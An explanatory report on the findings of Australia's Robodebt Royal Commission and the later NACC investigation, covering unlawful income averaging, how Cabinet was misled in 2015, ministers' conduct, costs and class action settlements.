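# Main findings of the Robodebt Royal Commission

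## What Robodebt did and why the report called it "neither fair nor legal"

Robodebt was an Australian government program that raised debts against current and former welfare recipients from 2015 to 2019. It compared the earnings people had declared to the welfare agency with the earnings their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed and the recipient did not explain why, the government spread the employer's figure evenly over the year or the period of employment and used the result to demand money back. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts based only on this averaging, and in 2020 it announced refunds.

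The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme examined how this came about. The government established the public inquiry on 18 August 2022 under Catherine Holmes, a former Chief Justice of Queensland. She delivered her report on 7 July 2023, and a corrected edition followed on 11 July. A royal commission can compel witnesses to testify and departments to hand over documents, but it cannot convict or punish anyone. Holmes did refer named people to other bodies, in a chapter that stayed sealed until 2026. She did not have to meet the criminal standard of proof. Her findings about what officials knew are not verdicts, and they often rest on what was "more likely than not", the language of civil cases.

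Most of the evidence was documentary. The Royal Commission counted more than 958,000 documents produced by the Commonwealth (the federal government) and 115 witnesses who gave evidence over 303 hours of hearings. It explained that direct evidence of what had happened was so scarce that the report had to quote emails and briefs at length. The report runs to more than 990 pages and makes 57 recommendations, on subjects ranging from debt collection to the training of government lawyers (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023).

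### From tax data to debt collector

Two departments shared responsibility for welfare. The Department of Human Services (DHS) paid benefits through Centrelink, and it designed and ran Robodebt. The Department of Social Services (DSS) looked after social security policy and law. Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's benefit for a fortnight depends on what they actually earned in that fortnight. Someone who has no work in a given fortnight gets support for it, regardless of what they earned six months earlier.

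DHS had matched its records against tax data for years before Robodebt. Holmes describes the older practice in her overview to the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (Tasmanian Times, 2023). A mismatch then led to an inquiry. Each year, compliance officers selected the roughly 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. They read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to provide more specific pay information.

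Robodebt started from 866,857 mismatches in three financial years, 2010–11 to 2012–13, and the government later added more years. DHS sent each recipient a letter that gave an income figure and a period of employment and directed them to a website to confirm or correct both. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Recipients now had to prove that they did not owe a debt, sometimes for work done five years earlier, whereas DHS had previously had to prove that they did. DHS's own website had told people to keep payslips for six months, and some of the employers had since gone out of business.

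If a person gave no satisfactory answer, the system averaged the employer's figure across the fortnights in the period. It did the same if the person logged on and confirmed the figure. Some people confirmed it because the total for the year was right, and nobody warned them what would follow. Wherever the averaged income was high enough to have reduced the benefit, the system recorded an overpayment and raised a debt, often with a 10 per cent penalty. DHS then deducted money from current benefits or required former recipients to agree to repayment arrangements. It sent debt collectors after people who did not respond, and it could take their tax refunds.

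Recipients often did not reply to DHS's letters, and DHS had reason to expect this. In pilots in May and June 2015, about 60 per cent did not respond, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). DHS sent letters to whatever postal address or online account it had on file, and people who had left the welfare system years before might well have moved. Averaging was supposed to be the fallback, but it became the main method. By 27 January 2017, DHS had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

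In a simplified, invented example, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then nothing for the next 13. She earns too much to receive any benefit while she works, and she receives the full $500 a fortnight while she is out of work. She has declared everything correctly and owes nothing.

Her employer reports $26,000 for the financial year. Spread over 26 fortnights, that is $1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no job. An income of $1,000 would cut her $500 benefit by half of $900, or $450. The system therefore treats $450 of each payment as an overpayment, and the false debt comes to 13 × $450 = $5,850. The penalty would add another $585.

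The same calculation would not have harmed a person who earned a steady $1,000 all year, because the average would have matched their real income. Exact employment dates would have protected the woman in the example by placing the $2,000 payments in the right fortnights. But employers did not have to report a period more precise than the financial year.

### Why averaging alone was unlawful

To raise a debt, an official needs evidence that a person received more than the law allowed. The amount allowed depends on the person's actual earnings each fortnight. An annual total divided by 26 is not evidence of those earnings, because the same total fits many working patterns. DSS's lawyers had raised this problem in 2014. In late 2019 the Commonwealth settled a case brought by Deanna Amato, who had a Robodebt, and the Federal Court declared that averaged employer data could not satisfy a decision-maker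 that a debt existed.

Parts of the Act permit income averaging in limited situations, which helps explain why DHS could defend it for so long as established practice. The DHS staff who conceived the Scheme relied on one of those provisions, section 1068-G8, but Holmes called their reading a complete misunderstanding. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary of her account, DHS used averaging relatively rarely before 2015, usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other information. If a recipient could confirm regular pay throughout the period, the average fairly represented their actual income and DHS could properly use it. Under Robodebt, DHS used averaging without that supporting evidence.

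DHS's best answer was that it averaged income only as a "last resort", after giving recipients a chance to supply better information. Holmes did not accept that this made any legal difference, and it is hard to see how it could, because a person's failure to answer a letter is not evidence of which weeks they worked.

In 2014, DHS staff compared averaged debts with debts worked out manually, and just over 95 per cent of the averaged amounts differed. That percentage doesn't measure the size of the errors or whom they favoured. But every debt notice demanded a specific sum, and DHS had reason to think before the Scheme began that nearly all such sums would be wrong.

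DHS figures showed that about 80 per cent of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt. In the public debate in early 2017, critics called the remainder a "20 per cent error rate", while DHS denied that these were errors. The larger problem was with the debts themselves, because most of them were based on averaging.

The scheme had other legal gaps. The letters told people "You need to tell us", but DHS did not issue them as formal notices under any of its statutory powers to require information, and Holmes found no sign that anyone had considered the question. The 10 per cent penalty had an even weaker legal basis. It depended on concluding that the recipient had broken the law by failing to report a change in income, which DHS inferred from the average.

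### The grounds for "crude and cruel"

Holmes wrote that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She acknowledged that some recipients did owe money, and that people with irregular pay could find it hard to avoid mistakes when reporting it each fortnight. But she objected to how the process treated everyone it affected. It was long and stressful for people who could prove they owed nothing. Others undoubtedly paid money they did not owe because they were not practically or psychologically able to prove otherwise. Those who had been overpaid could not find out by how much or why.

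The Scheme was cruel partly because it stigmatised recipients. Ministers defending it spoke of fraud and honest error together, although the evidence before Holmes was that welfare fraud was minuscule. Recipients told her they felt vilified and worn down. Many first learned of a debt from a debt collector. DHS paid its collectors on commission and required them to warn people of the severe measures it could take against those who did not pay.

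DHS tried to treat vulnerable people differently by placing "vulnerability indicators" on their files, but Holmes judged the attempt hopelessly inadequate. Officials decided that the indicators for released prisoners and for people with heavy caring duties were irrelevant to debt reviews. For at least some of the time, staff helped only people with a current indicator, not those with just a documented history of difficulty. In September 2015 DHS learned that one man had anxiety and depression and had reported suicidal thoughts, but his record did not carry the indicator it should have. He later died by suicide.

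The mothers of two young men who had died by suicide gave evidence on their sons' behalf. Holmes also knew of a third death that appeared to have resulted from a letter sent in 2017, and she was confident that there were others. She gave no total because Services Australia (formerly DHS) could not supply one, and she found it difficult to see how anyone could gather the figure reliably. She had no doubt that some people had taken their own lives because of the despair the Scheme caused them, and that their families were living with the loss.

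### Automation, and a reform still in preparation

Holmes found that automation, by taking people out of the process when the Scheme began, was "a key factor in the harm" that followed. Officers had once reviewed about 20,000 files a year, but from September 2016 the online system sent 20,000 notifications a week, and in most cases DHS intended that no member of staff would look at the file.

The illegality came from the averaging rule rather than from automation. Staff were already using averaging to raise debts manually in 2015. In early 2017 DHS restored a manual step before any averaging, but between 52 and 66 per cent of debts over the financial years 2017–18 to 2019–20 still involved averaging. A human check is little use if staff apply the same unlawful rule, so a remedy needs to change the rule as well.

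Her two recommendations on automation go some way towards that, though she asked the Commonwealth only to consider these reforms, not to legislate. In recommendation 17.1 she proposed a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Wherever agencies automate decisions, people should have a clear path to review, departmental websites should explain the process in plain language, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. In recommendation 17.2 she proposed giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical soundness, fairness, bias and ease of use.

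The government accepted the proposal to consider a legal framework, as iTnews reported in *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. A public consultation ran from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills, now tells departments in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) that a system making administrative decisions under legislation needs express legislative authority. In July 2026 the government assigned the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework for federal agencies, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

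No such framework was law by late 2026. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September, and The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* describes it as a way to implement both recommendations. A report on her website, *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), said the government was unlikely to support the bill while its own consultations continued. OPAX's parliamentary tracker, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), lists no stage after the day of introduction.

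In a welfare system separate from Robodebt, the employment department suspended some of its most severe automated penalties for jobseekers because of IT errors and failures to implement social security policy. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported that the department confirmed in October 2026, more than two years later, that the penalties would resume. Advocates objected that the government had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decision-making.

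### What it cost, and who has been repaid

The government budgeted for savings of $4.772 billion from the Scheme between 2014–15 and 2021–22. It saved an estimated $406.196 million, less than a tenth of that. Building, running, suspending and unwinding the Scheme cost an estimated $971.391 million, leaving a net cost of about $565.195 million, a figure the Commonwealth accepted. DHS had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size, and it had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries when the online system failed. Holmes added that officers had already reviewed the most promising files from those years and had probably collected most of the money there was to find.

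Published totals for people and debts differ, mainly because they count different things. The most recent are in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment that approved a new class action settlement.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 866,857 | Mismatches in the first three financial years, before anyone had established a debt | Tasmanian Times |
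| About 433,000 people; at least $1.763 billion | People against whom the Commonwealth unlawfully asserted debts, and the total it asserted | Beach |
| About 381,000 people; about $751 million | People from whom it recovered money, and the amount | Beach |
| Some 381,000 people; $746 million | Refunds, as Holmes reported them in 2023 | Tasmanian Times |
| $1.751 billion | Debts written off, as Holmes reported them in 2023 | Tasmanian Times |

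The write-off total is so close to the total asserted that it must include debts people had already repaid, so the refunds are not additional. *Accountability and justice*, an earlier paper calling for a royal commission, estimated the debts at $1.73 billion. Information Age reported a much larger figure from class action lawyers, who said more than $2.4 billion had been "won or refunded". Refunds and compensation together fall well short of that, so the lawyers' figure must also include cancelled debts.

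Holmes thought a compensation scheme would be too complex to set up and preferred an increase in welfare payments, SBS reported. Compensation has come through the courts instead. Recipients began a class action on 19 November 2019, the same day the government announced the end of debts based solely on averaging. The government settled a year later, on the day set for trial, and in June 2021 the Federal Court approved a payment of about $112 million.

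The Royal Commission uncovered thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The documents prompted two members of the class action, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, to apply in September 2024 to appeal against the 2021 settlement. They wanted to add a claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that an official knew an act was unlawful and likely to cause harm, or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The Commonwealth agreed to settle in 2025. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland, in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, said it would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history if the court approved it.

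Beach did so on 23 June 2026. The Commonwealth must pay up to $548.5 million on top of the original $112 million: $475 million in compensation, up to $13.5 million in legal costs and up to $60 million for administration. The Commission's net cost figure includes none of this. The misfeasance claim never went to trial, although Beach thought it was stronger for the period from 2017, when the Scheme's problems were apparent and the government continued it.

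About 125,000 people registered for a share of the settlement, according to SBS. Those who paid money they did not owe on an averaged debt can take a fixed $1,750 without proving loss. People who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can take $1,000 if they show that the averaged debt caused them loss. Anyone in these groups can instead choose an individual assessment, which caps compensation for psychiatric injury at $50,000. The settlement also covers people who suffered psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. People who received a letter and then a debt calculated from their own income details get nothing.

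Gordon Legal, the firm that ran the class action, expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start paying individual assessments in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

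## How Cabinet was misled in 2015

On 25 March 2015 the Expenditure Review Committee, the Cabinet committee that decides on budget spending and savings, approved Robodebt. The proposal did not mention income averaging or the government's own legal advice that the method might not be lawful. The officials who wrote the proposal had known about both for at least two months. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), the federal body that investigates corruption among public officials, examined these events again after Holmes had finished the Royal Commission. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the NACC's report, traces the drafting through emails, sometimes hour by hour.

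### A misread section and a one-sentence advice

The idea of working out people's benefits from annual tax data came from the compliance branch of DHS, where Jason Ryman, a director, proposed it in a minute on 23 June 2014. He wrote that the legislation was "not a barrier", because section 1068-G8 of the Social Security Act allowed averaging. He thought the obstacle was departmental policy, which allowed averaging only as a last resort, and he suggested using the government's deregulation agenda to change it. His manager, Scott Britton, approved the minute.

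According to the Attorney-General's Department, they had misread the section, but neither was a lawyer, and Holmes found no evidence that they knew then that their plan was unlawful. A DHS lawyer did warn them about accuracy in July, suggesting that letters mention a possible debt without quoting a figure. Ryman told colleagues that this "would appear to defeat the purpose".

DHS took the idea to DSS in October 2014. Two DSS officers told the NACC years later that they had thought it laughable, or so bad that it made them want to swear, but they gave DHS no sign of this and sought advice instead. On 7 November David Mason, from the means testing branch, replied that averaging was not consistent with the legislation and that he could not see how anyone could defend such debts in a tribunal or court. In the formal DSS legal advice of 18 December, the lawyer Simon Jordan wrote that a debt based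 on "smoothing" (the officials' word for averaging) "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework".

DSS officials did not read Jordan's "may not" as mere doubt, although it was softer than Mason's wording and someone who wanted the proposal to go ahead could have read it that way. But they told DHS nothing until January, when they said their lawyers had confirmed that the method did not accord with social security law. By then DHS had its own draft for Cabinet, with a checklist stating that the legal risk had been assessed and that no legislation was required. The NACC found no evidence that anyone had consulted a DHS lawyer about either answer.

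### The brief that Morrison signed

Scott Morrison became Minister for Social Services on 23 December 2014. A week later Kathryn Campbell, the secretary (chief official) of DHS, briefed him, and he asked for options to protect the integrity of welfare spending, particularly against fraud. In a January interview he said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", according to Holmes's overview, as quoted in the Tasmanian Times. DHS offered him the averaging proposal, with estimated savings of $1.2 billion.

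The early drafts disclosed what the proposal would require. On 15 January Malisa Golightly, the DHS deputy secretary in charge of the work, sent a version to Campbell and to the office of Marise Payne, the Minister for Human Services. It described an "income smoothing methodology" and warned that this would need a change of policy and perhaps of legislation.

DSS deputy secretary Serena Wilson received advice on 16 January that the law would not support the debts. On 20 January DSS made the same objection in written comments to DHS, adding that it felt "particularly strongly" about this measure. Mark Withnell, the DHS general manager responsible for the proposal, asked his staff for a response. Ryman drafted one and asked two colleagues, "Hand on heart time – any exposure?" Withnell did not use the draft, and he, Ryman and Britton later accepted that it did not sensibly answer the legal point.

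On 22 January Andrew Whitecross of DSS told Withnell in a teleconference that averaging alone could not establish that someone had been overpaid. By Whitecross's account, Withnell did not dispute this. He replied that DHS lacked the resources to gather the extra information, and that it would not reach $1.2 billion if it left out the doubtful cases. Later that afternoon he sent Golightly a new description of the proposal, from which he had removed every reference to averaging and to the need for legislation. The same day, Ryman stopped a colleague from asking DHS's lawyers directly about averaging, writing, "I think we are very safe."

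DSS got the warning about legislation restored, though in a milder form than its staff had first drafted. Golightly had complained that DSS made some of its points too forcefully. Withnell suggested either changing "would" to "may" or presenting the need for legislation as DSS's view, and Golightly chose to present it as DSS's view.

Golightly signed the resulting Executive Minute on 12 February and Morrison signed it on 20 February. Page 10 included DSS's advice that legislative change "would also be needed to implement this initiative". Page 2, however, stated that DHS could do the work under existing arrangements, but that new policy and legislation would strengthen it considerably. The minute did not mention averaging by name. Holmes acknowledged that a reader would not immediately see that the proposal relied on averaging, or that this was why it needed legislation. Morrison agreed that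 the two departments should keep working on legislative changes.

### "No change"

Within a week, the plan for legislation had been dropped. Wilson told the NACC that Golightly rang her on about 25 February to say that Morrison wanted to proceed without legislation. Wilson said she checked with her staff and rang back to say DSS insisted that there could be no change in how income was calculated without new legislation.

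On the morning of 27 February, Withnell and Britton met two DSS officials, Murray Kimber and Paul McBride. Withnell told them that DHS had revised the proposal and would not use averaging to calculate debts. Withnell admitted to both inquiries that he had said this, and McBride confirmed it. Britton did not remember Withnell saying so and said it would have surprised him, because he had always understood averaging to be the essence of the plan.

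After the meeting, Withnell had Ryman rewrite the New Policy Proposal, the document that would describe the measure to Cabinet. Ryman deleted a passage explaining that DHS would spread the tax office's figure evenly across the period of employment. He replaced it with an assurance that read, in the version that reached the committee, "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". But DHS still planned to check the same 866,857 people.

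In the checklist at the end, the answer to "Is legislation required?" was again "no". The question could be read as being only about whether Parliament had to authorise the spending, or as being about whether the measure would be lawful without a new Act. Holmes accepted that the answer could go beyond spending and reflect the responsible department's advice. On that reading, ministers were being told that DSS, which knew the law, was satisfied. In fact, DSS's lawyers had not withdrawn their advice. DHS had no advice of its own on whether this use of averaging was lawful, and still had none in January 2017.

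Some DSS staff were uneasy. On 2 March one of them emailed a colleague about getting new legal advice, noting that the checklist said no legislation was needed and that some of the assumptions behind the earlier advice had changed. Withnell's assurance was damaging because, if averaging had gone, the 2014 advice no longer seemed to apply. Just over three weeks after the email, Morrison took the measure to the committee as one of 51 social services proposals.

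### What Holmes concluded about each of them

Holmes found that Withnell had engaged in "deliberate conduct designed to mislead Cabinet". He knew that DHS intended to use averaging, had read DSS's advice, and was central to choosing the words that hid both. Holmes could not conclude that Ryman or Britton had meant to mislead Cabinet, although both had seen DSS's objections.

Golightly was responsible for developing the proposal and heavily involved in clearing its drafts. She had also forwarded Withnell the written objections from DSS. Holmes concluded that she knew the final version was misleading.

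The case against Campbell is more circumstantial. Her office received drafts of the New Policy Proposal on 3 March, and Holmes thought it more likely than not that Campbell had read at least one. Campbell accepted that the document was apt to mislead Cabinet but called her failure to correct it an "oversight". Holmes thought such an oversight would be extraordinary for someone so senior. Holmes concluded that Campbell knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent because Morrison wanted it and the government could not make the savings without averaging.

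The January emails partly support Holmes. On the afternoon of 22 January, Campbell received a draft brief that described averaging and, less than two hours later, one that did not. She replied that the brief was "much more 'punchy'" and pointed out a mistyped year, so she evidently read it closely. That does not prove she later noticed what was missing from the document for Cabinet.

Holmes accepted that Wilson did not know DHS would go ahead with averaging and took no part in misleading Cabinet. But she found that Wilson avoided asking too closely how the measure could work without averaging, because DHS was resisting DSS's advice and the minister wanted the proposal. Holmes based this finding partly on Wilson's later conduct, including her dealings with the Ombudsman.

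Payne had seen more than most ministers. DHS had sent her the January draft, which explicitly described averaging, and in her notes of a February phone call with Golightly she asked what they could do without legislating. Even so, Holmes found that Payne was entitled to rely on the assurance in the New Policy Proposal and had no reason to expect her officials to act contrary to it. Holmes wrote that whether Payne should answer politically for her department was a matter for Parliament and the electorate.

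Holmes held Morrison to a stricter standard. He was the minister responsible for social security law, and he put the proposal to the committee. She found that he knew averaging was the main basis of the new approach and that DSS had advised that it needed legislation. The New Policy Proposal was "a complete reversal of the legal position without explanation" (quoted in *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*). In Holmes's view, Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to make the obvious inquiry about why the advice had changed. She accepted, however, that his department should have warned him of the legal problems (The New Daily, 2023).

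Morrison also testified that officials had described the kind of averaging proposed in the Executive Minute as something DHS had long done, a "foundational way" of working. Holmes found that this evidence was untrue.

### Morrison's reply, against the documents

Morrison rejected every adverse finding on the day the Royal Commission's report came out. He called them "wrong, unsubstantiated and contradicted by clear documentary evidence", according to The New Daily (2023), and said he had acted in good faith on his department's advice that no legislation was needed. On the day the NACC published its report, Morrison (2026) argued in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* that the proposal came from officials, that he had no part in running the Scheme because it began after he left the portfolio, and that DSS had withheld its advice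 that legislation was required.

The documents confirm the first claim, since Ryman wrote his minute six months before Morrison became the minister. The second claim gets the dates wrong. DHS ran its pilots in May and June 2015 and started the manual version of the Scheme on 1 July, while Morrison was still Minister for Social Services. He held that post until September, and only the online system came later.

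The third claim is partly right. DSS's advice was in the Executive Minute that Morrison signed, so nobody withheld it from him in February. However, DSS failed to insist on it in March, when the checklist contradicted it. Morrison could reasonably have taken the new answer to mean that the departments had solved the problem, as he had asked them to. That explanation would be stronger if he had believed that averaging was no longer part of the plan. But he gave evidence that he understood averaging to be normal practice, which does not explain why it had needed legislation in February but not in March.

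### Six referrals and a change of course

Holmes put her referrals of named people in a separate chapter and recommended that it stay sealed to avoid prejudicing future court cases. She sent relevant parts to the NACC, the federal police, the public service commissioner and the law society of the Australian Capital Territory. In *Robodebt Royal Commission Confidential Chapter*, Attorney-General Dreyfus (2024) announced in November 2024 that the government would publish the chapter at the first appropriate opportunity. According to Canberra Daily, it did so in 2026, after the NACC had reported.

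Holmes had referred six people to the NACC: Withnell, Wilson, Campbell, Morrison, Catherine Halbert of DSS and Annette Musolino, the chief lawyer at DHS. The referrals of Withnell and Morrison, and part of Campbell's, concerned events in 2015. The others concerned events in 2017 and 2018. In the sealed chapter, she went further about Morrison than she had in public. She wrote that the evidence raised the question of whether he knew the proposal was misleading or had dishonestly refrained from asking, but she did not answer it.

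On 16 April 2024 a deputy commissioner of the NACC decided to take no action on any of the six. After complaints, the Inspector who oversees the NACC investigated and found that its head had mishandled a declared conflict of interest involving one of the six, through a mistake of law or fact that amounted to "officer misconduct". The NACC then appointed Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, to reconsider the decision. In February 2025 he decided that an investigation into all six would be in the public interest.

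A different deputy commissioner, Kylie Kilgour, led the investigation. The NACC heard 39 witnesses in private, including all six people referred to it. Kilgour had to decide whether each of the six had engaged in corrupt conduct, which covers a breach of public trust by an official and anything that adversely affects the honest or impartial performance of official duties. She applied the civil standard of proof, as Holmes had, and required stronger evidence for more serious allegations.

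She found serious corrupt conduct by Withnell in the events of 2015, but none by Campbell or Morrison. Wilson was the only other person she found corrupt, for misleading the Ombudsman in 2017.

### Where the two inquiries disagree

Holmes and Kilgour agree that the New Policy Proposal was misleading and that Withnell acted deliberately. Holmes found that he set out to mislead Cabinet, whereas Kilgour based her finding on his misleading DSS officers while the proposal was being prepared. The two findings are compatible, since his false assurance to DSS helped the false description reach ministers.

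Holmes and Kilgour disagreed about Morrison, partly because they had to answer different questions. Holmes asked whether he had met his responsibility to inform Cabinet properly, which a minister can fail to do through carelessness. Kilgour asked about dishonesty and bad faith. On those questions alone they could both be right, but Kilgour also wrote in her conclusion, which Morrison quotes, that she did not accept that he "should have realised the NPP was misleading". She reasoned that ministers were expected to rely on their departments and that he had done so. She blamed the departments, and DSS above all, for not telling him that the measure needed legislation. In effect, she made an allowance for Morrison that Holmes had made only for Payne.

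The documents do not settle which standard is right, but they show that Morrison had reason to question the checklist, because he had signed a brief containing the opposite advice 33 days earlier. The emails and drafts described here don't show anyone telling him that the checklist was wrong, so it is hard to conclude from his failure to question it that he was dishonest.

Morrison also says the NACC showed that his rejected evidence was true. The NACC did find a longstanding practice of averaging as a last resort, after a compliance officer had investigated thoroughly and still lacked information. This makes it more believable that someone described averaging to him as established. But Holmes also knew that DHS had used averaging for years. She didn't believe that anyone had told him it was established practice to use it in the way the Executive Minute proposed, and the more careful practice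 the NACC found doesn't show that anyone did.

The dispute about Campbell appears to be about the facts. Nettle had already decided that each referral, as Holmes framed it, alleged corrupt conduct within the legal definition. Kilgour, in clearing Campbell, was therefore presumably not satisfied that Campbell had been knowingly involved in misleading the committee. Holmes had inferred Campbell's knowledge from her seniority, her access to the drafts and the government's need for the savings.

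Nobody will be prosecuted on a referral from the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), including the two people it found corrupt. A criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the law bars prosecutors from using key admissions that witnesses made during the investigation. Withnell had told the NACC that he always knew the proposal involved averaging. The NACC concluded that without that evidence there would be reasonable doubt about his state of mind and the extent of his involvement.

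### Changing what Cabinet sees

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) makes six recommendations on budget documents, which closely follow from the failures of 2015. It recommends that every New Policy Proposal state whether the measure needs new legislation to be lawful, separately from the question of authority to spend. Officials should attach any legal advice on that point when they circulate the proposal to ministers and other agencies, and state whether the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's central legal practice, has reviewed and agreed with it. The proposal checklist should make clear who is advising on each legal risk and what their advice is. The other two recommendations would require the welfare departments to document the assumptions behind their savings estimates and show them to the finance department.

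Under these rules, Jordan's sentence should have reached the committee along with the checklist that contradicted it. The rules offer less protection against what Withnell did on 27 February, because an official who falsely says that a proposal has changed can also say that the old advice no longer applies. A review by the Government Solicitor would help only if the solicitor learned how the measure would actually work.

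In her last recommendation, Holmes proposed repealing section 34 of the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts Cabinet documents from release. The government would also amend the Cabinet Handbook so that labelling a document a Cabinet document would no longer be enough to keep it confidential. Officials would have to identify a public interest reason for withholding all or part of it.

Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek write in *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report* that the government has accepted 56 recommendations in full or in principle. Holmes made 57. The ministers' count leaves out her unnumbered proposal on Cabinet documents, which their statement does not mention. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the changes to the budget process are now in place. It considered them sufficient and made no recommendations of its own.

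## What the report found about later ministers and public service culture

Holmes thought the government should have abandoned Robodebt, or drastically revised it, at the beginning of 2017. By then the online system had been sending letters in bulk for about four months, and its unfairness, cruelty and probable illegality were apparent. Stopping would have prevented enormous misery and much of the expense. According to the Attorney-General's Department, she found that the government instead chose to "double down". It attacked complainants in the media and kept falsely claiming that the system had not changed at all.

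Holmes criticised four of the later ministers who held the two welfare portfolios. Christian Porter was responsible for social security policy and law, while Alan Tudge, Michael Keenan and Stuart Robert ran the Department of Human Services at different times.

### Tudge and the people who complained

Tudge became Minister for Human Services in February 2016 and described welfare compliance as a crackdown. He knew that fraud was a very small part of welfare compliance and that people were confusing it with honest mistakes, but he issued no correction. When he returned from leave in January 2017, criticism of the online system was at its height. He repeatedly asked DHS for information, and some of what it sent him was wrong.

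He did make changes, including the manual step before averaging, and Holmes accepted that he partly wanted a system that was easier to use. But his messages to the prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, convinced her that saving face was a large part of his motive. Cassandra Goldie, who led the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), a peak body for welfare groups, also wrote to him. He responded to her points about implementation but did nothing about her two basic objections, that recipients had to disprove their debts and that DHS was averaging their income.

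Holmes accepted that Tudge believed Cabinet's decision bound him to keep those features, but pointed out that he could still have investigated the problems and taken them to a more senior minister.

Holmes's harshest finding about Tudge was that his use of information about recipients in the media, to distract from criticism and discourage it, "represented an abuse" of his power as a minister. The government's counter-attack included singling out recipients who had complained. Holmes thought Tudge's conduct all the more reprehensible because many of the people it was likely to affect were vulnerable and relied on his department for their livelihood.

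By July 2017 Tudge also knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families partly blamed the Scheme. He had asked DHS to look into one of the deaths. DHS made a superficial check of whether staff had followed procedure, which could not have shown whether the debts were sound. Holmes found that Tudge failed to order a comprehensive review of the Scheme or to consider whether it was too harmful to continue.

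Tudge, Porter, Robert and Morrison all denied wrongdoing when the report came out, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2023). Tudge can fairly say that DHS misinformed him and that Cabinet had approved the Scheme, but neither point rebuts the finding about the media, because Cabinet's approval did not require him to use recipients' information against them.

### What Porter and Keenan took on trust

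The New Daily reported that Porter was Minister for Social Services from September 2015 to December 2017. He also stood in for Tudge over the summer of 2016–17. Holmes accepted that he might not have fully understood the online system. But he knew that it averaged people's income, and she wrote that "it did not take a genius" to see the likely result for anyone whose pay varied.

Porter was confident that the Scheme was legal because of his general knowledge of how proposals reach Cabinet. He did not know what this New Policy Proposal contained, or whether it mentioned averaging. Holmes concluded that he "could not rationally have been satisfied" on that basis. He should at least have directed DSS to produce any legal advice it had.

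The misleading 2015 checklist was still causing harm under later ministers. Holmes observed that later ministers may assume Cabinet proposals have been rigorously checked, and Porter assumed roughly that about a proposal he had not read. Paul McBride, an official in Porter's own department, DSS, attended a meeting about the Scheme in mid-January 2017, but Holmes found that he took no step to make sure Porter was told it was unlawful. A direct request from Porter should have produced the 2014 DSS legal advice.

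Keenan, who took over DHS on 21 December 2017, has a better excuse. His department told him that the Scheme's legal basis was "sound" and that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal departments, had endorsed the Scheme's capacity to work out debts accurately. The Ombudsman's 2017 report did not support the claim that he had endorsed it. Keenan testified that he would have read the report and had relied on it. Holmes thought a close reading would have shown him that it differed from the department's description.

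He also knew that averaging could produce inaccurate debts, and ACOSS had raised its concerns with him. In June 2018 he nevertheless approved a proposal to let DHS stop people with Robodebts from leaving the country, and added, "We can go harder with this measure." Holmes found that he had failed in his responsibility to satisfy himself that his department was acting lawfully. She held him to this demanding standard, despite the reassuring brief he had received, because he had reasons for doubt, the consequences would be dire if the Scheme was illegal, and his department was still causing hardship.

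### Robert and Cabinet solidarity

Robert was the minister by June 2019, when recipients were already challenging averaging in the Federal Court. The Australian Government Solicitor had said in draft advice that one of them had good prospects of winning. Robert never received a copy, and he told the Royal Commission it would be extraordinary for officials to leave such important advice out of a written brief. Holmes agreed that the omission was remarkable but found that he learned of the advice and its effect on 4 July 2019.

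In interviews, Stuart Robert kept defending the accuracy of the debts. He explained why at a hearing in March 2023: "I had a massive personal misgiving, yes. But I'm still a cabinet minister" (quoted in The New Daily's *Stuart Robert admits to making false statements to support robodebt scheme*, 2023). He was relying on Cabinet solidarity, the convention that ministers publicly support Cabinet's decisions even if they argued against them in private. Commissioner Holmes asked whether that meant he could "misrepresent things to the Australian public", according to Women's Agenda's *The missed opportunities of "dutiful cabinet" men*.

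In her report, the Commissioner accepted that the convention required Robert to support the Scheme, but not to vouch for its figures. He had made statements of fact about the accuracy of the debts, "citing statistics which he knew could not be right". Bill Shorten, the minister who spoke for the new government, quoted her answer in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*: "Nothing compels Ministers to knowingly make false statements". This seems right, because a minister can defend Cabinet's decision to run a program, but the accuracy of the debts is a question of fact that Cabinet cannot decide.

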